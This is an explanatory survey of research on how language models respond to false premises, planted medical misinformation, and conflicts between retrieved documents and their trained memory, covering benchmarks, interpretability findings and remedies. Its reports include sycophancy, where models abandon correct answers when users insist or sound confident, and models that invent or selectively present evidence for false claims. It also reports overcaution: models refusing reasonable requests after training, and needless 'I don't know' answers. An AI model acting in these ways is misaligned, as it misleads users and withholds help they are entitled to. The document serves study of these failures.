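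Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that six models hallucinated in an average of 66% of cases without the caution and 44% with it. GPT-4o did best, at 53% without the caution and 23% with it, while a distilled version of DeepSeek exceeded 80% without it. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, had little effect.

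Answers to questions about invented terms are easy to score, because any substantive elaboration on something that doesn't exist is unsupported. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used invented terms in 45 of its 100 orthodontics questions for this reason. But invented terms make it harder to tell why a model failed. No training text identifies a newly invented disease as fictional, so a model can only detect that the name is unfamiliar, and it may treat the name as a rare disease or a misspelling.

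*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced this to 7.67%. If that prompt only warned of possible errors, as in the first study, it contained no medical information, so GPT-5 could usually recognize the suspicious detail but didn't act on this by default. Every case contained a fabrication, so the test couldn't show how often a cautious GPT-5 would also doubt a real but rare disease.

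*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the 2025 experiment as unlike real clinical use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the cases. Real notes presumably contain more typing and copying errors than imaginary diseases. The problem is at least as large with these ordinary errors, since ClashEval found that models adopt believable errors more readily than absurd ones.

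### False advice in hospital notes

The same group's next study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used more realistic material. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds: real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 scenarios written by doctors. One altered summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

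Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted false recommendations in discharge notes more often than myths from social media. The researchers think confident medical language makes models more likely to accept a claim. That may be right, but the notes and the posts also contained different falsehoods. Popular health myths have been debunked many times online, so training probably taught the models the truth about them more thoroughly than the truth about a recommendation that a doctor made up for the experiment. Putting the same claim in both a note and a post would separate the effect of style from that of the claim.

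Sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because one of the models' tasks was to detect misinformation, so pleasing the user would have meant looking for faults. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models tuned for medical use did consistently worse than general-purpose ones. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) extends tests with planted misinformation to finance and law, at two levels of difficulty.

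### Requests that the models could have refused

The clearest evidence that models defer to false prompts comes from requests about drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) first showed that five models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. They then asked the models for text that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. An example would be asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen.

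GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21. All five models are more than two years old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

When Chen and colleagues then told GPT-4o that it could reject the request, it rejected 31 of the 50. When they also gave it a hint to recall the relevant facts, it rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Permission to refuse contained no information about drugs, so the first 31 rejections suggest that GPT-4o had been deferring to the user. The other 16 suggest a different problem, that a model can state a fact when asked directly but fail to use it during another task. The split between these two causes is only rough, because the hint alone might have prevented some of the first 31 errors.

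A model given permission to refuse may also do so simply to comply with the prompt. With both additions, Llama3-8B went from 1 to 33 rejections that lacked the correct explanation.

Training models to reject illogical requests also made them refuse some reasonable ones. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests paired with rejections. It then rejected all 100 new illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12, and gave the right reason for 79 of them. It also improved on requests about singers, writers and places. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama3-8B complied with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues regard this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a firm estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious drawback for most products.

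### How firmly the user states the claim

Another way to test whether a model lacks a fact or is deferring to the user is to keep the claim the same and vary how sure the user sounds. If the model disputes the claim in a neutral question but supports it when the user sounds sure, it probably had learned the fact.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways:

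1. a neutral question
2. a question with a tentative belief in the claim
3. a question that takes the claim for granted
4. a request to write a report or article supporting it
5. a demand for such a text with evidence and citations

A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or was neutral. The table shows how often models disputed the false claims, averaged over the five wordings. The first column shows results for each model with reasoning off or set to its minimum.

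| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Even with reasoning, the models left between 26% and 42% of false claims unchallenged. For the most strongly worded claims, the range was 37% to 70%. Stronger wording also made the models more likely to agree with true claims, as one would expect if they were deferring to the user's confidence.

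Both kinds of failure probably contributed to these rates. About 80% of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for inventing misleading statements about Wikipedia articles, so models must have lacked many of the relevant facts. The two strongest wordings also changed the task. A person who asks for an article supporting a claim hasn't asked whether it is true, and a model may write a one-sided article as a debating student would. The reader still gets a false text, but its causes may differ from those of a wrong answer.

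Some of the improvement from reasoning also came from greater scepticism towards all claims, true or false. Reasoning raised the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B disputed by 12.5 percentage points, but lowered the share of true claims it agreed with by 7 points.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those, it then made small factual errors as it gathered supporting evidence, and built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of the responses, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a written text. A correct document might have prevented the small factual errors, but it's less likely to help a model that leaves out evidence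 it already has.

### Questions that have no good answer

Sometimes the right response to a false premise is to decline to answer the question as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. False premises are one of six categories. The others include questions that nobody can answer, that have answers that may be out of date, or that lack necessary information, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the user hasn't given it.

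The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. An answer that points out the false premise counts as abstention, even if it then gives other information. A small language model judged the answers and was right about 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct answers to checkable problems teaches them to always give a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in general in a similar way.

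This seems to contradict Sathyanathan and colleagues, who found that reasoning helped. But in both studies reasoning made models more decisive, which helps them reject false claims but hurts when the right response is that nobody can tell. On claims that were partly true and partly false, where Sathyanathan and colleagues counted only a neutral response as correct, reasoning cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 25.7% to 7.9%.

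Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. These failures aren't due to a missing fact, and they aren't necessarily sycophancy, because a model may have learned to finish every task with an answer regardless of who is asking.

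OpenAI later ran the benchmark on two of its reasoning models and reported a recall of 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.44 for the older o3, so gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly half of the questions on which it should have abstained. Most of the benchmark's categories do not concern false premises, although OpenAI presents it as a test of them. The improvement could have come mainly from questions with missing information, which OpenAI had specifically trained gpt-5-thinking to handle.

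### Users who insist

Arguing with a model after it has given the right answer is a fairly direct test of sycophancy, because the model has already shown that it can produce that answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes one such test, EchoBench, in which a confident user proposed a wrong answer to a question about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Some specialist medical models exceeded 95%, partly because they had trouble following instructions. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians were the most persuasive.

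Deferring to a senior physician is sometimes reasonable. A model that is only 60% sure what an image shows should take an expert's opinion seriously, just as it should a reliable document. To tell sensible updating from sycophancy, researchers would also need trials in which the model is wrong and the physician is right. A sycophantic model would change its answer about as often whether the physician was right or wrong, while a good reasoner would change it more often when the physician was right.

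Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training on human ratings, which favour agreement. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks and attributed it to training rather than to a quirk of any one system.

Training can also reduce sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too sycophantic, and it trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as part of the reward. On OpenAI's test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking. In early tests with real users, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

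Yet GPT-5 accepted invented medical details more often than GPT-4o did. One plausible reason is that the model accepts details in a patient's case as given information, much as it would accept a retrieved document, rather than to agree with the user. Training against flattery wouldn't necessarily change that. The subtitle of *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes deference to sources and agreement with users as "not interchangeable".

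Common scoring methods can fail to distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that defers to the user. In one test in that paper, a judge gives a response 1 if it challenges the false premise and 0 if it accepts it, so both models would get 0.

### Whether a search would help

There is little direct evidence on whether retrieval helps when the user's own prompt is false. In an early test, Vu and colleagues (2023) added search results to prompts from FreshQA, their set of questions about changing facts and false premises. AbstentionBench includes FreshQA, but uses it to test whether models abstain when the answer has changed since their training cutoff. The Mount Sinai group planned to test retrieval tools after its 2025 experiment.

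In other experiments, models usually adopted a correct document's answer when their memory was wrong, so a search should help when a model accepts a false premise because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The models Kawada and Kellis tested gave more weight to tools than to users, so a search result might outweigh a user's mistaken claim, but the experiment did not compare the two directly.

However, the false claim stays in the context next to the correct document. In the experiment by Kortukov and colleagues, repeating a model's wrong answer in the prompt made the model more likely to keep it, even when that text was labeled "Unrelated text". A user's premise is more prominent and has no such label. Retrieval also happens only if the model starts a search, and a question that assumes a false claim gives it no obvious reason to check the claim.

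A false premise can also make the search go wrong. If someone asks why knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the search query may include that premise. Pages that repeat the myth should match the query well, but so should pages that debunk it, and how often each kind ranks first is an open question. The closest evidence is probably the experiment in which Zeng and colleagues searched Reddit for politicians' claims, but irrelevant posts may have caused much of the harm there.

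A system could avoid some of the errors caused by false prompts by checking the premise separately before answering. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests having a model list a question's presuppositions and label each one true or false. It concludes that weak checking makes answers to general questions worse.

If most questions have true premises, a system that checks for false ones could correct more users who are right than users who are mistaken. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would correct 40 users who were mistaken and 95 who were right. If it wrongly flagged only 2%, it would correct 19 users who were right.

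## Studies of what happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can trace the calculation that produces an answer and change parts of it. This can help explain why the model follows a document, whereas counting its answers shows only how often it does. In small open models, researchers have found some parts that make the document's answer more likely and others that make the remembered answer more likely. Strengthening or weakening these parts changes many answers. But a change that makes a model follow correct documents tends to make it follow false ones too.

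### How a transformer scores the next word

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

The heads and feed-forward layers each add a vector to a running total. At the end, the model multiplies the total by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Because the total is a sum, the score for token t splits into parts:

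$$z(t) \;\approx\; w_t \cdot h_0 \;+\; \sum_{l} w_t \cdot a_l \;+\; \sum_{l} w_t \cdot u_l$$

Here w_t is the row for token t, and h₀ is the vector the model starts with. The heads in layer l add a_l, and the feed-forward layer adds u_l. The formula is approximate because the model rescales the total before the last multiplication.

Researchers can therefore estimate how far each part favours one answer over another. If a head adds 3 to the score for "London" and 1 to the score for "Warsaw", it multiplies the odds of "London" against "Warsaw" by e², or about 7.4. They can also score the running total partway through the stack to see which token is ahead at that point, a technique called the logit lens.

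### Heads that copy and heads that recall

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They mostly studied Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights and 384 attention heads. Using 200 prompts, they identified one head that favoured the capital learned in training and one that favoured the capital in the prompt.

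Yu and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by various numbers. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 had the largest effect. Over all 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution instead of just removing it, so the result shows that one head can control these answers, but not that the model normally relies on that head alone. They had less success in making the model prefer its memory, and they warn that the method doesn't necessarily work on other tasks.

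*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes conflicts between a prompt and what the model learned in training as a competition between copying and recall. The prompts stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The study found that a few attention heads largely determined whether the next word was "Google" or "Apple", mainly by raising or lowering the score of the copied word. The score of the remembered word stayed much the same.

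Other work has found attention heads that take part in recall, so memory is not confined to the feed-forward layers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ParamMute* that Jin and colleagues (2024) identified separate context heads and memory heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that can turn the name of a country into its capital by itself.

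Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the iPhone-style experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, even though the original study was meant to include only facts the model knew. After they removed the faulty prompts, the main findings held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. But in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads were much less specialized. One head strongly favoured the copied word, while recall was spread over several.

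They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and the false answer's score fell markedly. Some of the model's apparent reliance on the context was probably a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. Over half of Ortu and colleagues' prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and adjusting the attention heads they had identified also failed on subjects that were rare in those prompts.

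### Unsupported answers from correct documents

Retrieval systems usually produce longer answers than these. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other texts that models wrote from documents, in which people marked the hallucinations. Sun and colleagues treated the documents as accurate, so a hallucination here is a statement that the document contradicts or doesn't support.

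They calculated two scores for each token of an answer:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert} \qquad\qquad P = \text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The external context score, E, measures how closely the answer resembles the text a head attends to. It compares e, the average vector for the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention from the head, with x, the vector for the latest token. The parametric knowledge score, P, measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted next token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of difference, to compare the probabilities before and after the layer.

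E was higher for sound answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads most closely linked to hallucination were often those that copy tokens. P was higher for hallucinated answers in the later feed-forward layers.

To test for cause and effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with noise, and separately multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of supported answers, and did so more than the same changes to neighbouring heads or layers. This is good evidence that these heads and layers matter for writing supported answers, but weaker evidence that the feed-forward layers were adding remembered facts, because P measures any change in the prediction, whatever its source.

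Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model had overlooked the relevant passage. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases, the model attended to the right part of the document but lost the information later. Retrieving a better passage would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

The two scores together make a hallucination detector. Given one hallucinated and one sound answer from Llama2-7B, the detector gave the hallucinated one a higher hallucination score about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best rival method. For Llama2-13B the figures were 82% and 81%. Most of the detector's accuracy came from the context score. With Llama3-8B, a version of the detector reached 73% with the context score alone, 61% with the memory score alone and 75% with both. On RAGTruth, the context score was the better predictor for all three models, so the evidence is stronger for weak copying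 than for overactive memory.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

Huang and colleagues studied conflicts in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. They built a test, CoFaithfulQA, from six existing question sets. They asked a model each question five times without documents and kept the question only if it gave the same answer at least three times. GPT-4o and another model then both had to judge that this answer contradicted the document. This left more than 7,000 conflicts. In a sample of 900 questions, human annotators agreed with the models' labels about 90% of the time.

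With the correct document in its prompt, Llama3-8B still gave its wrong remembered answer 10.9% of the time. The rate was lower in a similar test by Kortukov and colleagues. They did not require repeated answers, so firmer memories probably explain some of the difference. When a model's answers to a question had all differed, it repeated the wrong answer only about 3% of the time after reading the document. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 10.5% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 15.3% for the one with 14 billion. Prior bias therefore seems to be a bigger problem for small models with a firm false memory than it appeared in the earlier tests.

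Huang and colleagues traced the wrong answers to feed-forward layers in the later part of Llama3-8B, where more neurons were active for wrong answers than for right ones. They set the output of eight of these layers to zero, then trained the model to prefer answers based on documents. They also tried each step separately and switched off other parts for comparison:

| Version of Llama3-8B | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
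| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Eight layers off and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention off instead, and training | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Random feed-forward layers off, and training | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Training the model and switching off the chosen layers each brought most of the benefit alone. After training, switching off the layers lowered the rate of remembered answers by only 0.8 points. Switching off attention in the same layers worked almost as well, so the experiment is only weak evidence that feed-forward layers are the main cause.

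The choice of layers is also open to question. Huang and colleagues called an answer unfaithful if the answer the model gave without documents contradicted the document. The extra activity may therefore indicate wrong or uncertain answers in general, rather than memory overriding a text.

Switching off the layers also raised the correct answer's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, from 7.4 to 46.9, even with the document in the prompt. Training then lowered it to 1.6. The rise is hard to reconcile with the good result for the untrained version in the table. When Huang and colleagues switched off ten layers instead of eight, the model's use of documents dropped sharply, so some of these layers must do more than recall facts.

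### Right answers that disappear in later layers

In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) used the logit lens to track how the right answer ranked across the model's layers. In one example, the document dates the start of Britain's "right to buy" housing scheme to 1980, but the model answers 1979. In 282 of 500 such conflicts from Natural Questions (56%), the right answer ranked first at some layer but later dropped from first place. In 128 of these, it stayed first until the last step.

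Ma and colleagues conclude that the model often takes in the right answer and that feed-forward layers then suppress it. The figure of 56% may overstate how often this happens, because an answer counts if it ranks first at any one of many layers. Ma and colleagues also accept that some changes in rank may be part of normal processing. It would help to know how often a wrong answer briefly ranks first when the model goes on to answer correctly.

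Their method, CoRect, tries to undo the suppression without knowing the right answer:

1. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions.
2. It chooses a token t that the full prompt makes more probable and that receives attention in the document.
3. It finds every feed-forward layer whose output u_l lowers the score of t.
4. It adds a correction to each of those layers:

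$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w_t}{\lVert w_t \rVert^2}\,w_t$$

If a layer lowers the token's score by 2, α = 1 cancels the reduction. α = 1.5 adds 3, so the layer raises the score by 1. The correction always favours the chosen token, whatever the layer was doing before. Better answers therefore show that CoRect chose good tokens, but not that the corrected layers held the outdated facts.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ortu and colleagues, who found that attention mattered more than feed-forward layers. Both could be right, because earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues suggests that feed-forward layers store facts and attention heads then extract them from the subject's name. The tests also differ in difficulty, since repeating a word from the previous sentence is simpler than finding an answer in a long passage.

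### The same changes with false documents

Ma and colleagues also tested CoRect on passages with swapped answers like those of Longpre and colleagues, and likewise counted the swapped answer as correct. The table gives the share of answers that matched the passage, before and after the correction:

| Model | Real passages | Passages with a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% → 72.7% | 70.5% → 80.2% |
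| Llama3-8B | 68.7% → 71.2% | 60.7% → 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3% → 56.3% | 44.5% → 70.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 44.2% → 49.0% | 49.3% → 76.5% |

Every model's larger gain came from following false text, partly because the real passages often agree with the model's memory, which leaves less to correct. But the changes in the last column would make someone using a search tool worse off.

The ParamMute results have the same problem. Before the changes, Llama3-8B gave the document's answer 63% of the time on CoFaithfulQA, where the documents are right, and 23% of the time on ConFiQA, where they are false. Afterwards it gave the document's answer 70% of the time on both. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose from 62% to 68% with right documents and from 8% to 72% with false ones. The two tests use different questions, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the changes made both models much more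 likely to give a false document's answer.

None of these methods checks whether the document is true, so they are better suited to tasks that require answers faithful to the document than to open web search.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the models most people use. The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion weights, and most of the questions have one short answer. The experiments also don't cover models that write out their reasoning before answering, which could compare a document with what they learned in training as part of that reasoning. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on most commercial models because they don't have the weights.

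### Where the balance is learned

Pretraining partly determines whether a model follows its memory or the prompt. Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appeared in it. The model was more likely to keep the capital it remembered when the country appeared often, and less likely to adopt a false capital from the prompt when the false capital appeared often, perhaps because a well-known city such as Beijing is firmly associated with another country. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, kept more of their remembered answers, starting with those for the countries mentioned most often.

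Developers then use instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this tuning first makes models rely more on context and then less, even though many of the requests come with a text to work from. They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public datasets and regularly tested them with passages that contradicted what they had learned in training.

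Early in tuning, the rate at which Llama2-7B followed passages about invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Across all the tests, the rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would not notice the decline.

Goyal and colleagues attribute a model's reliance on memory to training examples it can answer without the text. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to use the passage to answer a question about her instrument, but if the passage is about Einstein, it can answer from memory. At first, the model does worst on examples like Emmy's, so they influence its weights the most, and it learns to use the passage. Once it can answer those, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can improve on them by using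 its memory.

They tested this explanation by changing the training data:

- Removing the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model was not just memorizing the facts in the test.
- Training only on examples that came with a text did not prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text almost eliminated it.

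The third result strongly supports their explanation. They also prove that the rise and fall occurs in a simplified transformer with one layer. If c is the answer in the text and a is the remembered one, the model's preference for the text after t training steps is

$$M^{(t)} = \frac{p_t(c)}{p_t(c) + p_t(a)}$$

Under the proof's assumptions, M rises in the first step and falls in the second. The proof covers only those two steps, so the evidence for full-sized models comes from the experiments.

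Two later papers connect the balance to the tuning data. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that tuning can weaken a model's ability to use text from the user. In a 2024 version of the paper, they reported that examples depending on such text were rare in all three datasets they examined. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with supporting text attend to documents more and rely less on memory, but do worse on factual questions when they have no document.

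The decline may not occur in larger or newer models. The three models that Goyal and colleagues tuned date from 2023, and in the more recent test on Vietnam's provinces, five models almost never gave an outdated answer when the only passage they received was correct.

Goyal and colleagues also added passages with swapped names to the tuning data, to teach the model to rely on the text over its memory. With one such example for every ten in the original dataset, the model followed altered biographies more often. But it did no better when told to end a famous quotation with a different word, and its accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test with true passages, fell from 76% to 62%.

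## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce the harm from conflicts by making models follow their documents more closely, rely more on memory, choose between the two, or decline to answer. Making a model follow its documents corrects more outdated memories, but it also makes the model repeat more of the documents' falsehoods. Methods for choosing between documents and memory have reduced that harm in tests. When the document is right, some methods reduce accuracy little or not at all, while one lowered it by almost 18 percentage points.

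### Following the document more closely

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which changes how a model picks each token and requires no training. In their example, LLaMA reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won two. Their method scores every possible next token twice, with and without the document, and exaggerates the difference:

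$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\,z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here z is the model's score for token y_t, c is the document, x is the question and y_{<t} is the answer so far. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "two" leads "three" by 3 points without the document and by 1 point with it. Ordinary decoding with the document still picks "two". At α = 1, the lead becomes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the model picks "three".

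At α = 1, the document's answer wins if the document removes more than half of the remembered answer's lead. At α = 0.5, it has to remove more than two-thirds. The formula doesn't depend on whether the document is true, so at α = 1 a false page that cuts a correct answer's lead from 3 points to 1 also changes the answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, with real passages and with the swapped answers that Longpre and colleagues had made. They counted the swapped answer as correct. These are the shares of answers that matched the passage, before and after the change:

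| Model | Real passages | Passages with a swapped answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 22.8% → 32.1% | 16.1% → 36.8% |
| OPT-30B | 29.4% → 35.5% | 14.7% → 29.0% |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

In a search tool, the last column shows how often the model repeats a falsehood, and that rate nearly quadrupled for LLaMA-30B. ParamMute and CoRect, which change the model's internal calculations, had a similar effect. The method suits summarization better. It raised LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles.

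FLAN-T5 had already learned to answer from passages, and it did slightly worse on real passages with the correction. Newer models also follow correct documents most of the time, so they have less to gain from such methods. With GPT-4o's rates from ClashEval, a memory that is right 70% of the time and documents that are right 80% of the time, a model would be about 82% accurate. A remedy that made it follow every document would lower its accuracy to 80%.

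Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, try to stop context-aware decoding from making some answers worse. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) presents another contrastive version of the method, also meant to keep answers faithful to the context.

Developers can also train a model to follow altered text. For this purpose, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built the 99,094 examples in *Faithfulness-QA* from two standard question sets, using a program to swap the answers in the passages, much as Longpre and colleagues had done. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the model is meant to learn to answer "Amritsar".

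An automated audit of 200 examples found no faults, but it covered only one of the two sources. In an example from the other source, the printed passage still contains "Maldives", which the program should have replaced with "Sri Lanka". Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its effect is unknown. The closest evidence is from Goyal and colleagues, who got mixed results when they added swapped names to tuning data.

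### Telling the model which source to trust

A simpler remedy is to state in the prompt which source has priority. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three such instructions on two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5:

- **Context only:** answer from the documents, or say "I don't know".
- **Context first:** use memory only if the documents don't help.
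- **Memory first:** use the documents only if unsure.

Answers were scored on whether they followed the instruction, not on whether they were true. If a passage was false and the instruction was to use only the context, the false answer counted as correct. The passages agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Every model followed all three instructions across all three types of passage on fewer than half of the questions.

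The same instruction could also have opposite effects on different models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, switching to "context only" lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 points and raised Qwen's by nearly 20 when the passages contradicted what the models had learned in training. So a developer can't assume that a prompt tuned for one model will work on another.

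The "context only" instruction also caused unnecessary refusals. When the relevant passage agreed with the model's memory, it lowered accuracy by up to 12.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and up to 4.1 for the smaller Llama. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong only under this instruction. Depending on the model and the question set, 52% to 98% of the wrong answers were "I don't know", even though the prompt contained the relevant passage.

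Even if a model followed instructions perfectly, the developer could only choose the right instruction by knowing beforehand whether it is more common for what the model learned in training to be outdated or for the retrieved pages to be false.

### Comparing the two answers

An alternative is to instruct the model to judge each conflict. Adding a cautionary line to the prompt greatly reduced how often GPT-5 accepted invented medical details, which suggests that models can judge some conflicts when asked.

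Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a more elaborate prompt with five steps:

1. Give the answer that the document implies.
2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

Their test, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as follows with the altered passages:

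| Prompt | Swapped name | Contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting text | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Told to override text that conflicts with established facts | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

A single instruction to override dubious text produced 10.5 of the 15.1 points gained over ordinary RAG. Both prompts helped with swapped names and contradictions but made no clear difference when a date had shifted, which is a serious gap if the main worry is outdated documents.

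Ordinary RAG scored 18 points higher with the altered passages than Gemini did with no documents, so the passages evidently still contained a lot of useful information. Chen and colleagues say that many alterations left other evidence for the right answer in place. Epi-Scale is therefore a milder test than one in which the whole document supports a falsehood.

They also ran that harsher test on 500 TruthfulQA questions, with the most common misconception as the only document. Ordinary RAG scored 15.0% and the five-step prompt 62.0%. They did not test Gemini on these questions without a document, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's correct memory the prompt preserved.

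With unaltered passages, the five-step prompt lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, probably in part because a model told to question every document will reject some good ones. Strangely, accuracy with the prompt was 11 points higher on altered passages than on the originals. The scoring may partly explain this, since Chen and colleagues matched answers as text, which they note may credit hedged or partial answers. They compared only the five-step prompt and ordinary RAG on the original passages, so the single instruction is untested there and may lower accuracy less.

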